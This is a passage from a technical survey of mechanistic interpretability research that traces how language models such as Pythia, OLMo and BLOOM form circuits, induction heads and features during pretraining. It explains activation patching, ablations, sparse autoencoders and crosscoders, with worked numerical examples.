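Entropy is the average amount of information, so ρ is zero if every word has the same label. They show mathematically that once ρ is large enough, completely removing a property raises the loss by an amount that grows at least roughly in proportion to ρ. Labels with only two values, such as whether a word starts a phrase, can carry little information about the text, so the small effect of removing them may be due to this as much as to anything particular to BERT.

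These removal experiments used a finished model. Repeating them at every checkpoint could show when a model begins to use a property, but the number of directions to remove would probably change during training. Each checkpoint would therefore need its own random comparison.

### Which components are enough to preserve the output

Researchers can also look for a small part of the activations that is enough to keep the output the same, instead of removing one property. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) does this at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven models. Four were next-token models (three from Pythia and one from OLMo) and three were masked-word models. The researchers used four standard mathematical methods to split the activations into components, which they call "concepts". A component need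 not match anything a person would recognise, such as "noun".

They then gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusted the weights to minimise

error in preserving the target + λ × sum of the weights

The second term, whose strength is λ, discourages keeping more components than necessary. If five of 100 components have a weight of 1, sixteen have a weight of 0.1 and the rest have zero, the weights add up to 6.6% of the maximum. The researchers rebuilt the activations from the weighted components, replaced the original activations with them and ran the model's remaining layers.

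The table compares three targets. The simple readout in the second row is a trained linear step that feeds a layer's activations straight into the model's output layer, so it is similar to a probe.

| Target to preserve | Components kept | Error in activations | Relative change in output | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.37 points |
| Predictions of a simple readout | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.014 | 0.47 points |
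| The model's own output | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.020 | 0.80 points |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1 in the third column. The activations rebuilt from 6.6% of the components were therefore almost as far from the originals as the average was, yet the model's predictions hardly changed. The relative change in output is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, divided by the original loss.

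Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small changes:

change in output ≈ ½ × sensitivity × squared error in activations

Sensitivity is how strongly the later layers respond to changes in the directions of the error. A squared error of 1 changes the output by 0.005 when sensitivity is 0.01, but a squared error of 0.1 changes it by 0.05 when sensitivity is 1. The selected components can therefore leave out a lot of readable information if the later layers barely respond to it.

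The size of the gap between 83.4% and 6.6% is less certain. The researchers used the same λ for every target, but the errors have different scales, so the penalty may have affected some targets more than others. Even if a set of components is enough to preserve the output, the model may not depend on that set, because another might do equally well.

Bernas and colleagues found that the replacement activations changed the output more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less at later checkpoints in EuroBERT-210M, one of the masked-word models. The Pythia trend may partly reflect how simple the early predictions are. When a model's output still depends mostly on word frequencies, the selected components have little context-dependent behaviour to preserve. The study set no threshold for sufficiency and did not follow individual components across checkpoints, so it does not date when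 concepts become sufficient, despite the paper's title.

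## Circuits and ablations across checkpoints

A circuit is the small set of connected components that suffices for one task. To identify one is to make a claim about how the model gets from input to output, whereas a probe shows what information the model's activations contain. By looking for the circuit at many checkpoints, researchers can see when its parts formed and whether the same mechanism is still at work after the task score has levelled off.

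### Finding a circuit

Much of this research uses sentences like the one that He and colleagues gave to GPT-2, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the model's preference with logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

A difference of 3 means that "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John".

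To find the components behind this preference, researchers also need a corrupted input, which is a similar sentence with a different correct answer. Tigges and colleagues used "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". Only one word differs, so any component whose activations differ between the two sentences responds, directly or indirectly, to that word.

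The researchers then run the model on the original sentence but give one component the activations it had on the corrupted sentence. This is called activation patching. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the component has an effect of 2. They can also patch a single connection, or edge, between two components. The components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP revises the activations at each position separately.

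Patching every edge in turn is slow. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects together:

edge score ≈ slope of the logit difference × (activation on the original − activation on the corrupted input)

Suppose an edge's activation is 2 on the original sentence and −1 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The edge's score is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This assumes the effect is linear, so the score can be wrong when the activation changes a lot. Tigges and colleagues used a refined version of this method that finds smaller and more accurate circuits.

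They kept the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and replaced the activations on all other edges with those from the corrupted sentence. The circuit is the smallest set of edges that achieves at least 80% of the full model's performance. If the full model has a logit difference of 3, the circuit's must be at least 2.4. They limited the search to circuits with at most 5% of the model's edges, so a successful circuit gives the right answer while at least 95% of the edges carry activations from a sentence with a different answer.

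This test shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Components outside the circuit may handle unusual inputs. Researchers have no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

### The sudden formation of induction heads

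The best-known circuit contains an induction head. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, gives each position information about the token before it, so the activations at "Dursley" record that "Mrs" came before. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the later one, the induction head, attends to positions whose previous token was "Mrs" and raises the logit of the token it finds there. This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model cannot have memorised.

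Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked at the formation of these heads in 34 transformers. They suspected that induction heads were behind most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions. They measured this with

in-context learning = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

In models with more than one layer, this gap stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it remained. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the beginning. Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models, which can't contain the two-layer circuit, didn't form induction heads and showed little in-context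 learning.

The errors also changed. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at predicting names that had already occurred but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The shared timing is not enough to show that induction heads cause in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be gaining a general ability to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would allow other mechanisms to form too. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so events at different times could easily appear simultaneous.

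They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could match against a mixture of the current and previous tokens:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

A key is the information at a position that a head compares with its query to set how much it attends to that position, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it.

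Olsson and colleagues also switched off individual heads in the small models at successive checkpoints. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. The researchers rated their evidence as follows:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
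|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The large models were not ablated, but one with 13 billion parameters had induction heads that handled more than exact repetition. One head worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Such hand-picked examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of the model's in-context learning those heads account for.

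The constant gap of 0.4 after the window is also weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same. Predictions at the 50th token kept improving, so predictions at the 500th must have improved by the same amount. Other mechanisms may have contributed to that improvement.

### Later findings on in-context learning

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. It concluded from ablations that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. Few heads belonged to both groups, and function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers. However, each group scored fairly high on the test for the other, so the distinction is not absolute.

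This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean falling loss over ordinary text, while many researchers use it to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. A head that repeats names in a novel may lower the loss a lot but contribute little to learning from examples. The sudden change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens remains well supported, but the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models looks weaker.

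Ablations at earlier checkpoints can also reveal contributions that have disappeared by the end of training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small model to find the right label among examples in its input. The model's loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, but the same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that those heads had helped to reduce the loss.

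According to Barez and colleagues, the same research found that many heads developed induction behaviour gradually and that their combined contributions produced the sudden improvement. A jump in performance therefore doesn't mean that any single component changed suddenly.

### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues extended circuit analysis across the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining. They tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. The tasks were simple enough for small models, and earlier studies had already examined how other models solve them.

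| Task | Input | Correct continuation | Change in the corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary gives the drink |
| Pronouns | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | a woman's name |
| Later years | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher | the first year ends in 01 |
| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "key" instead of "keys" |

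Models of different sizes tended to learn each task after a similar number of tokens and to reach similar final performance. The 70-million-parameter model was the main exception. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner. On the names task, the two largest models learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The heads that support these abilities also formed at similar times. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Successor heads, which turn "Thursday" into "Friday" or 11 into 12, formed around the same time. Name-mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. They formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the names task. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of an already likely token if it occurred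 earlier in the text, formed in the same period.

Tigges and colleagues are reasonably sure that these heads caused the abilities to emerge, because the heads contributed most to the circuits and formed no later than the abilities. The limit on how early the heads form could also explain why bigger models learn no faster. But the study did not run the stronger test of delaying a head's formation to see whether the ability would be delayed too. A later section describes training runs that suppress components in this way.

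Tigges and colleagues report similar emergence times across model sizes, but from one training run per size. Number copying emerged at very different times in the runs that Baherwani and colleagues compared, so the regularity across sizes may depend on the task.

### Changing heads, stable steps

In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, some heads changed function long after the model had learned the tasks. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model's score on the names task held steady. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 became better at the same job. Earlier studies had followed models for at most 50 million tokens, and the components they observed seemed constant once formed.

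These results come from tests of what each head can do. For name-mover heads, the researchers run a name directly through the head's weights and check whether it is among the five highest-scoring output tokens. The head's copy score is the share of names that pass this check.

To find out whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model solves the names task. The circuit has three steps:

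1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, also do this.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for "subject") use this information to direct the name-mover heads away from "John" and towards "Mary".
3. The name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

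For each step, the researchers measured how much of the work was done by heads of the expected types:

share = effect of ablating the identified heads / effect of ablating all heads that could influence the step

If ablating all the heads that feed into a step changes the logit difference by 4, and ablating only the identified ones changes it by 3, the identified heads' share is 75%. The researchers computed these shares at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed in the 160-million-parameter model, and at about a third of the checkpoints in larger models. The shares stayed stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The model continued to follow the same three steps even when a head lost its role.

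The evidence for a stable algorithm has gaps. If the identified heads account for 60% of a step, the other 40% comes from heads that the researchers could not classify, and those could have come to work differently without changing the share. The measurements begin only once every type of head is present, so they don't show how the model chose a name before then.

Circuits found at checkpoints before the model has learned a task are weak evidence of a mechanism. Suppose an early model favours "Mary" by a logit difference of only 0.05. A set of edges that gives 0.04 would pass the 80% rule, although both numbers may be noise. Researchers therefore cannot tell when a mechanism formed from the first checkpoint where their search finds a circuit.

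Tigges and colleagues also compared the members of the circuits found at different checkpoints:

similarity = number of components in both circuits / number of components in either circuit

Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. Circuit membership was more stable in larger models, but the pronoun circuits changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size also increased with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Larger models used more heads for the same role rather than more specialised ones.

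### Fact-recall circuits behind a flat loss

In the names task, the heads formed at about the same time as the ability. Factual recall is a clearer case of a mechanism developing while performance stays flat. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer transformer on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. They tested the model on new wordings of these facts, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences.

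They measured the loss on the words that state the attributes. A model that knows how common each birthplace is, but not who was born where, cannot get its loss below a fixed baseline. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, each one token long, the baseline would be log 100, or about 4.6.

The loss fell quickly to the baseline and stayed there until the model began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of individuals. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the plateau.

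Earlier research had shown how trained models recall such facts. Attention in early layers combines the parts of a name at its last token. MLPs then retrieve information about the person, and attention in later layers moves the relevant fact to the position where the model uses it.

To find out when the necessary attention developed, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model and saved checkpoints. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing each one's attention patterns with those from a saved checkpoint. The new models learned faster when the patterns came from later in the plateau, and had no plateau when the patterns came from after it. The first model's attention had therefore improved substantially while its loss was flat.

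Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those from before training. At that stage, the model attended less to the person's name and more to words such as "was born in", which are enough to predict common birthplaces. Its attention to names then increased throughout the plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to how training corrects errors. When the model predicts the wrong birthplace, the correction travels back through the attention paths. If the model barely attends to the name, little of the correction reaches the activations where it could store a fact about that person.

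Transplanting attention into new training runs gives stronger evidence than a match in timing, because it shows that better attention patterns shorten the plateau. But attention may not be the only cause. A model also has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to that person, which could explain why adding people prolongs the plateau. Models that used recurrence instead of attention also plateaued, and the researchers think the same argument about misdirected corrections applies to these models. They also expect similar plateaus for individual tasks in natural text, but describe this as speculation.

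### Ablations at every checkpoint

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words. "Lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". The researchers used 504 pairs of such sentences, for which people had rated how closely the two meanings were related. They measured how far apart the model's activations for the ambiguous word were:

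distance = 1 − (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the activations for "lamb" in the two sentences. The score is R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that these distances explain. It measures how well the activations match human judgements and does not depend on the model's answers.

R² rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). The 14-million-parameter model was then close to its final score of 0.15, but larger models continued to improve, and the 410-million-parameter model reached 0.52. The highest score was 0.60, compared with 0.64 for agreement among people.

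In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 increasingly attended from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly" as R² improved. To test whether these heads contributed to the improvement, the researchers ablated them at each checkpoint and, for comparison, ablated random heads. Trott reports that ablating the two heads had no effect early in training, before the model could distinguish the meanings. At later checkpoints, it lowered R² more than ablating random heads did, but not to zero. These results link the heads to the ability throughout its development, whereas ablating only the finished model would have linked them to it only at the end of training.

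This result does not show that these heads generally tell meanings apart. In every original test sentence, the informative word comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would look just as useful. Rivière and Trott therefore separated the words, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and in other sentences replaced the informative adjective with a verb or a noun. The heads in the 14-million-parameter model worked poorly after these changes. Some heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the informative word, so they may have a more general function.

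Ablations had less effect in the larger model, where several heads did similar work. Such redundancy is a general problem when testing components one at a time. Suppose either of two heads can supply the information a model needs to choose "Mary". Ablating one might lower the logit difference from 3 to 2.8, while ablating both might lower it to 0.5. A researcher who tested each head only on its own might conclude that neither matters much.

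Backup components particularly complicate comparisons across checkpoints. If a second head learns the same function as the first, ablating the first will have less effect than before, even if the first head has not changed. A shrinking effect can therefore mean that a component has lost its function or that it has gained a backup. Tigges and colleagues think such self-repair may explain why scores stayed stable when heads changed function, but they did not test this.

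### Arithmetic as many partial rules

The names task can be solved in three easily described steps. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms and may not show the same stability. When researchers looked for the algorithm models use for arithmetic, they found something less orderly.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four pretrained models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used only short arithmetic prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", that the model answered correctly. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produced the answer. Linear probes at the last position could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards.

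Within each of these later MLPs, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high performance. Many responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One was strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. No such rule gives the answer alone, but several together can. This invented example shows how for 226 − 68:

| Rule | Possible answers it supports |
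|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 150, 151, … 180 |
| The result ends in 8 | 8, 18, … 158, 168, 178, … |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | 140, 141, … 160 |

Only 158 gets support from all three rules, so it has the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the rules work independently and in no particular order. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that most activated it overlapped sufficiently with those the rule predicted.

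The larger circuit of attention heads and MLPs had a reported faithfulness of 96%. The researchers calculated this from

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The faithfulness score here is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer, so it can be high even when the model answers incorrectly. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the score is 0.95.

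Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristic neurons appeared throughout a language model's training, and that the collection gradually became more like the final one. Even at early checkpoints, these neurons accounted for most of the model's correct answers. The researchers found no switch from one method to another like the one in networks that grok modular addition.

In arithmetic, a rising score seems to reflect partial rules accumulating gradually, whereas recall of facts improved only after attention had developed during a plateau. The arithmetic result covers only single operations on two numbers, with each number and answer stored as one token. It does not show how a model learns to carry digits through a longer calculation or choose the right operation in a word problem.

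## Features shared and lost between checkpoints

Researchers can search a model's activations for recurring patterns, then work out what each pattern responds to. By contrast, a probe can find only a property that a researcher has chosen in advance, and a circuit explains one task at a time. Tracking the recurring patterns across checkpoints shows which ones the model keeps, drops or adds, even when its test score stays the same.

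### Why separate lists do not match

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more features than it has activations, so each feature is a direction that combines many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It turns the activations x at one layer into a much longer list f, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

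f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature on the current token, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. On the word "keys", for example, one feature might respond to plural nouns and another to metal objects. Training reduces the error in x̂ and penalises active features, so the SAE learns to represent each token with only a few features.

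If researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, they can't match features by number, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Matching them by similarity is also unreliable, because SAEs find different features even in the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one component of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. If a feature seems to vanish between two checkpoints, the second SAE may just have divided up the activations differently.

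### One list for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single list for all the checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic to compare layers and models. To compare checkpoints, researchers run each one on the same text. For every token, the crosscoder combines the activations x_c from each checkpoint c into one shared list of strengths:

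f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list, using a separate set of directions for each:

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Training minimises

loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_c,i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength f_i by the length of its direction d_c,i at every checkpoint. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight.

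Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on some token, and its directions at three checkpoints have lengths of 0, 1.2 and 0.8. The feature adds 3 × (0 + 1.2 + 0.8) = 6 to the penalty, before the penalty is multiplied by λ. Increasing the first length from 0 to 0.5 would add another 1.5, so it would lower the total loss only if it reduced the reconstruction error at the first checkpoint by more than 1.5λ. Training therefore shrinks a feature's direction towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does little to reduce the error.

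Two checkpoints share a feature, in this sense, if it responds to the same tokens in both. Its direction may be different in each.

### The relative indirect effect

A feature with a long direction helps to rebuild the activations, but it may not help the model choose a verb. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore measured each feature's effect on the answer in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, which each have about 1 billion parameters.

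For the first two models, the test was subject-verb agreement from BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs, with each sentence cut off before the verb. The researchers compared the log-probabilities of a wrong and a correct next token:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

indirect effect = m with the feature switched off − m normally

Suppose that after "The keys on the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.12 and "is" 0.05, so m is −0.88. Switching off a plural-noun feature changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.06, which raises m to −0.51. The feature's indirect effect is this increase, 0.37, and the positive sign means that the feature supported the right answer.

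The relative indirect effect is the share of a feature's total effect that belongs to each checkpoint:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, dividing each by their total of 0.20 gives shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The shares show when the feature matters most but not how much, since effects ten times as large would give the same shares. They also leave out the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks evenly shared between the two.

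The paper also describes a cut-off that sets average effects below 0.1 to zero. If it were applied separately at each checkpoint, the shares in this example would become 0, 0 and 1, and a feature that had grown steadily would seem to belong only to the last checkpoint. The published shares include values as low as 0.01, which would be hard to get that way, so the researchers may have used the cut-off only to select features.

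Switching off thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They took the slope of m at ten points between each feature's normal strength and zero, then multiplied the average slope by the change in strength. Such estimates can be wrong, so they checked them by switching off the ten most important features for each type of sentence. The rank correlation between the estimated shares and the relative damage from switching the features off averaged about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. For shares based on the lengths of the directions, it was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. The gradient estimates therefore seem good enough for comparing the most important features across checkpoints. The check didn't cover weaker features or groups of features that can replace one another.

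### New features behind a level score

To choose checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues looked for jumps in accuracy and for changes in the similarity of middle-layer activations.

| Model | Checkpoints (tokens read) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million; 1, 4 and 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2, 4, 33 and 3,048 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million; 6, 55 and 341 billion |

They trained crosscoders on neighbouring pairs of checkpoints and on the last three checkpoints of each model. Every crosscoder had 16,384 features and learned from about 400 million tokens of text. In the three-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia, about 215 features were active on a typical token.

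Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level to 286 billion. By 1 billion tokens, the model had begun to handle irregular plurals, as in "The octopi have". Even a bigram model could learn some of these cases, because the noun and verb are adjacent. Pythia-1B learned later to handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

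The features that supported these answers changed both while accuracy was rising and after it had levelled off. These examples come from the three-checkpoint crosscoder:

| The feature responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
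| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Words that end in "-ans" or "-ists" are usually plural, so a detector for either ending can help predict "are" without any general representation of plural nouns. Later in training, features for whole grammatical classes replaced these detectors. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost only at one of the two.

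The trend is less clear in the full list of features. Nine of the labelled features belong mainly to the last Pythia checkpoint. Three of them respond to grammatical categories, namely prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, and plural nouns in technical writing. Three others respond to names, two respond to line breaks, and the researchers could not interpret the ninth.

OLMo-1B gives weaker support for the trend. Its detector for nouns formed from verbs belongs to the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the earliest of the three, whereas the similar feature in Pythia appeared late. Of the seven features that belong mainly to OLMo's last checkpoint, three respond to line breaks. The evidence that the important features changed is stronger than the evidence that they became steadily more abstract.

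The model's predictions could also have changed while its accuracy stayed level. The indirect effect measures changes in the margin between the two verbs, which accuracy doesn't measure. If the margins grew after 4 billion tokens, some of the new features may have made the model more confident in answers it already got right. A change of features doesn't imply a new algorithm either, since Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads can change while the steps of a computation stay stable.

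The crosscoder also described the last checkpoint less completely than the first. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. A rise of 0.54 is equivalent to multiplying the probability of every correct token by about 0.58. The finished model may therefore use features for agreement that the crosscoder did not capture.

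### Features shared between languages

Bayazit and colleagues looked for features in BLOOM-1B that respond to several languages. Early in training, many important features responded to only one language. At 550 million tokens, for example, the model had a detector for the French word "et" ("and"). At 6 billion tokens, it had an English-only detector for main verbs, and most of its shared features responded to punctuation. Later checkpoints relied more on features that respond to several languages, such as one for "boss", "chef" and "jefe".

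The researchers describe this as single-language features merging into shared ones. A crosscoder shows the narrow features losing importance while a broader one gains it, but it doesn't show them combining. The timing varies, and some narrow features survive. A feature for words like "who" and "that" in five languages was already as important at 6 billion tokens as at 341 billion, and an English-only detector for "that" remained important alongside it.

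Bayazit and colleagues identified the ten most important features for subject-verb agreement in each of six languages and counted how many each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap for number agreement fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at 55 and 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

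Several differences could explain this. Hindi and Arabic have their own scripts and more complex agreement. In Hindi, for example, the verb can agree with the object, depending on whether the action is complete. Both languages also made up less of the training text, which was about 2% Hindi and 5% Arabic, compared with 15% French and 35% English. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

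The late rise in overlap is also weaker evidence of shared grammar than it seems. At least seven features are on both the English and French lists of those that matter almost exclusively at 341 billion tokens. Two of them respond to punctuation and brackets, and the researchers could not interpret the other five. The model clearly came to depend on the same features for English and French, but those features may have little to do with agreement rules.

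### A statistical phase and a feature-forming phase

Bayazit and colleagues compared at most three checkpoints at a time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints at once, including all 20 before step 10,000. They studied models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using crosscoders with up to 98,304 features, and measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its direction. To check this measure, they trained probes to predict from a checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. Longer directions went with smaller probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.87.

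Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then faded gradually. The others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Feature directions also changed sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to where they had been. Matching features by direction alone would have failed to identify the same feature before and after this change.

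Ge and colleagues propose that pretraining begins with a statistical phase, which covers the unigram and bigram stages described earlier. During this phase, the model's loss came close to the lowest possible for predictions based only on the frequencies of words and word pairs. In the feature-forming phase that follows, new features reduce the loss further. The turning point falls between Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, when Pythia-1B learned the harder kinds of agreement.

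The researchers also measured how much room the features take up. Each feature's dimensionality at a checkpoint is

dimensionality of feature i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (u_i · d_j)²

where u_i is the direction d_i scaled to a length of 1. Two features at right angles have a dimensionality of 1 each, for a total of 2. Two identical directions have 1/2 each, for a total of 1. In both models, the total fell before the turning point and rose afterwards, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller one. Ge and colleagues suggest that the starting features were squeezed together to make room for the new ones.

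The same two phases appeared in two more Pythia runs with different seeds and in a GPT-2 model. The evidence for the statistical phase is strong because it comes from the models' predictions and agrees with the earlier studies of word frequencies. The claim that few new features form during that phase depends more on the crosscoder, which is designed to find features active on few tokens and could miss a change that affects nearly all tokens. The turning point is approximate because Pythia has few checkpoints around it.

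After the turning point, more complex features tended to peak later. An AI model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a 0.31 correlation with peak time, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated sequences mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The latter range is long after induction heads form, so the features for repeated sequences may reflect more specialised uses of copying.

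Ge and colleagues also found that features replaced one another within a single task. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, appeared later, and three of these were each the most influential at different times. Switching off a few dozen of the top features disrupted performance on every task the researchers tried, but keeping only the top features was not enough to restore performance on the names task from the previous section.

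### Checkpoints, layers and labels

In Bayazit and colleagues' comparison, 282 of Pythia's 286 billion tokens lie between the last two checkpoints. The grammatical features could have replaced the word-piece detectors soon after 4 billion tokens or near the end. A feature that formed at 20 billion tokens and disappeared by 200 billion would not appear in the comparison. Ge and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they cut their checkpoints from 32 to 16, but that does not make the dates of individual features more precise.

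Bayazit and colleagues also examined only the middle layer of each model, so a word-piece detector that disappears from layer 8 of Pythia-1B may still be active in an earlier layer. Ge and colleagues' results make this plausible. They trained crosscoders on all 12 layers of the smaller Pythia model and found that most features in the first two layers, which tend to represent single tokens, had been there since the start of training.

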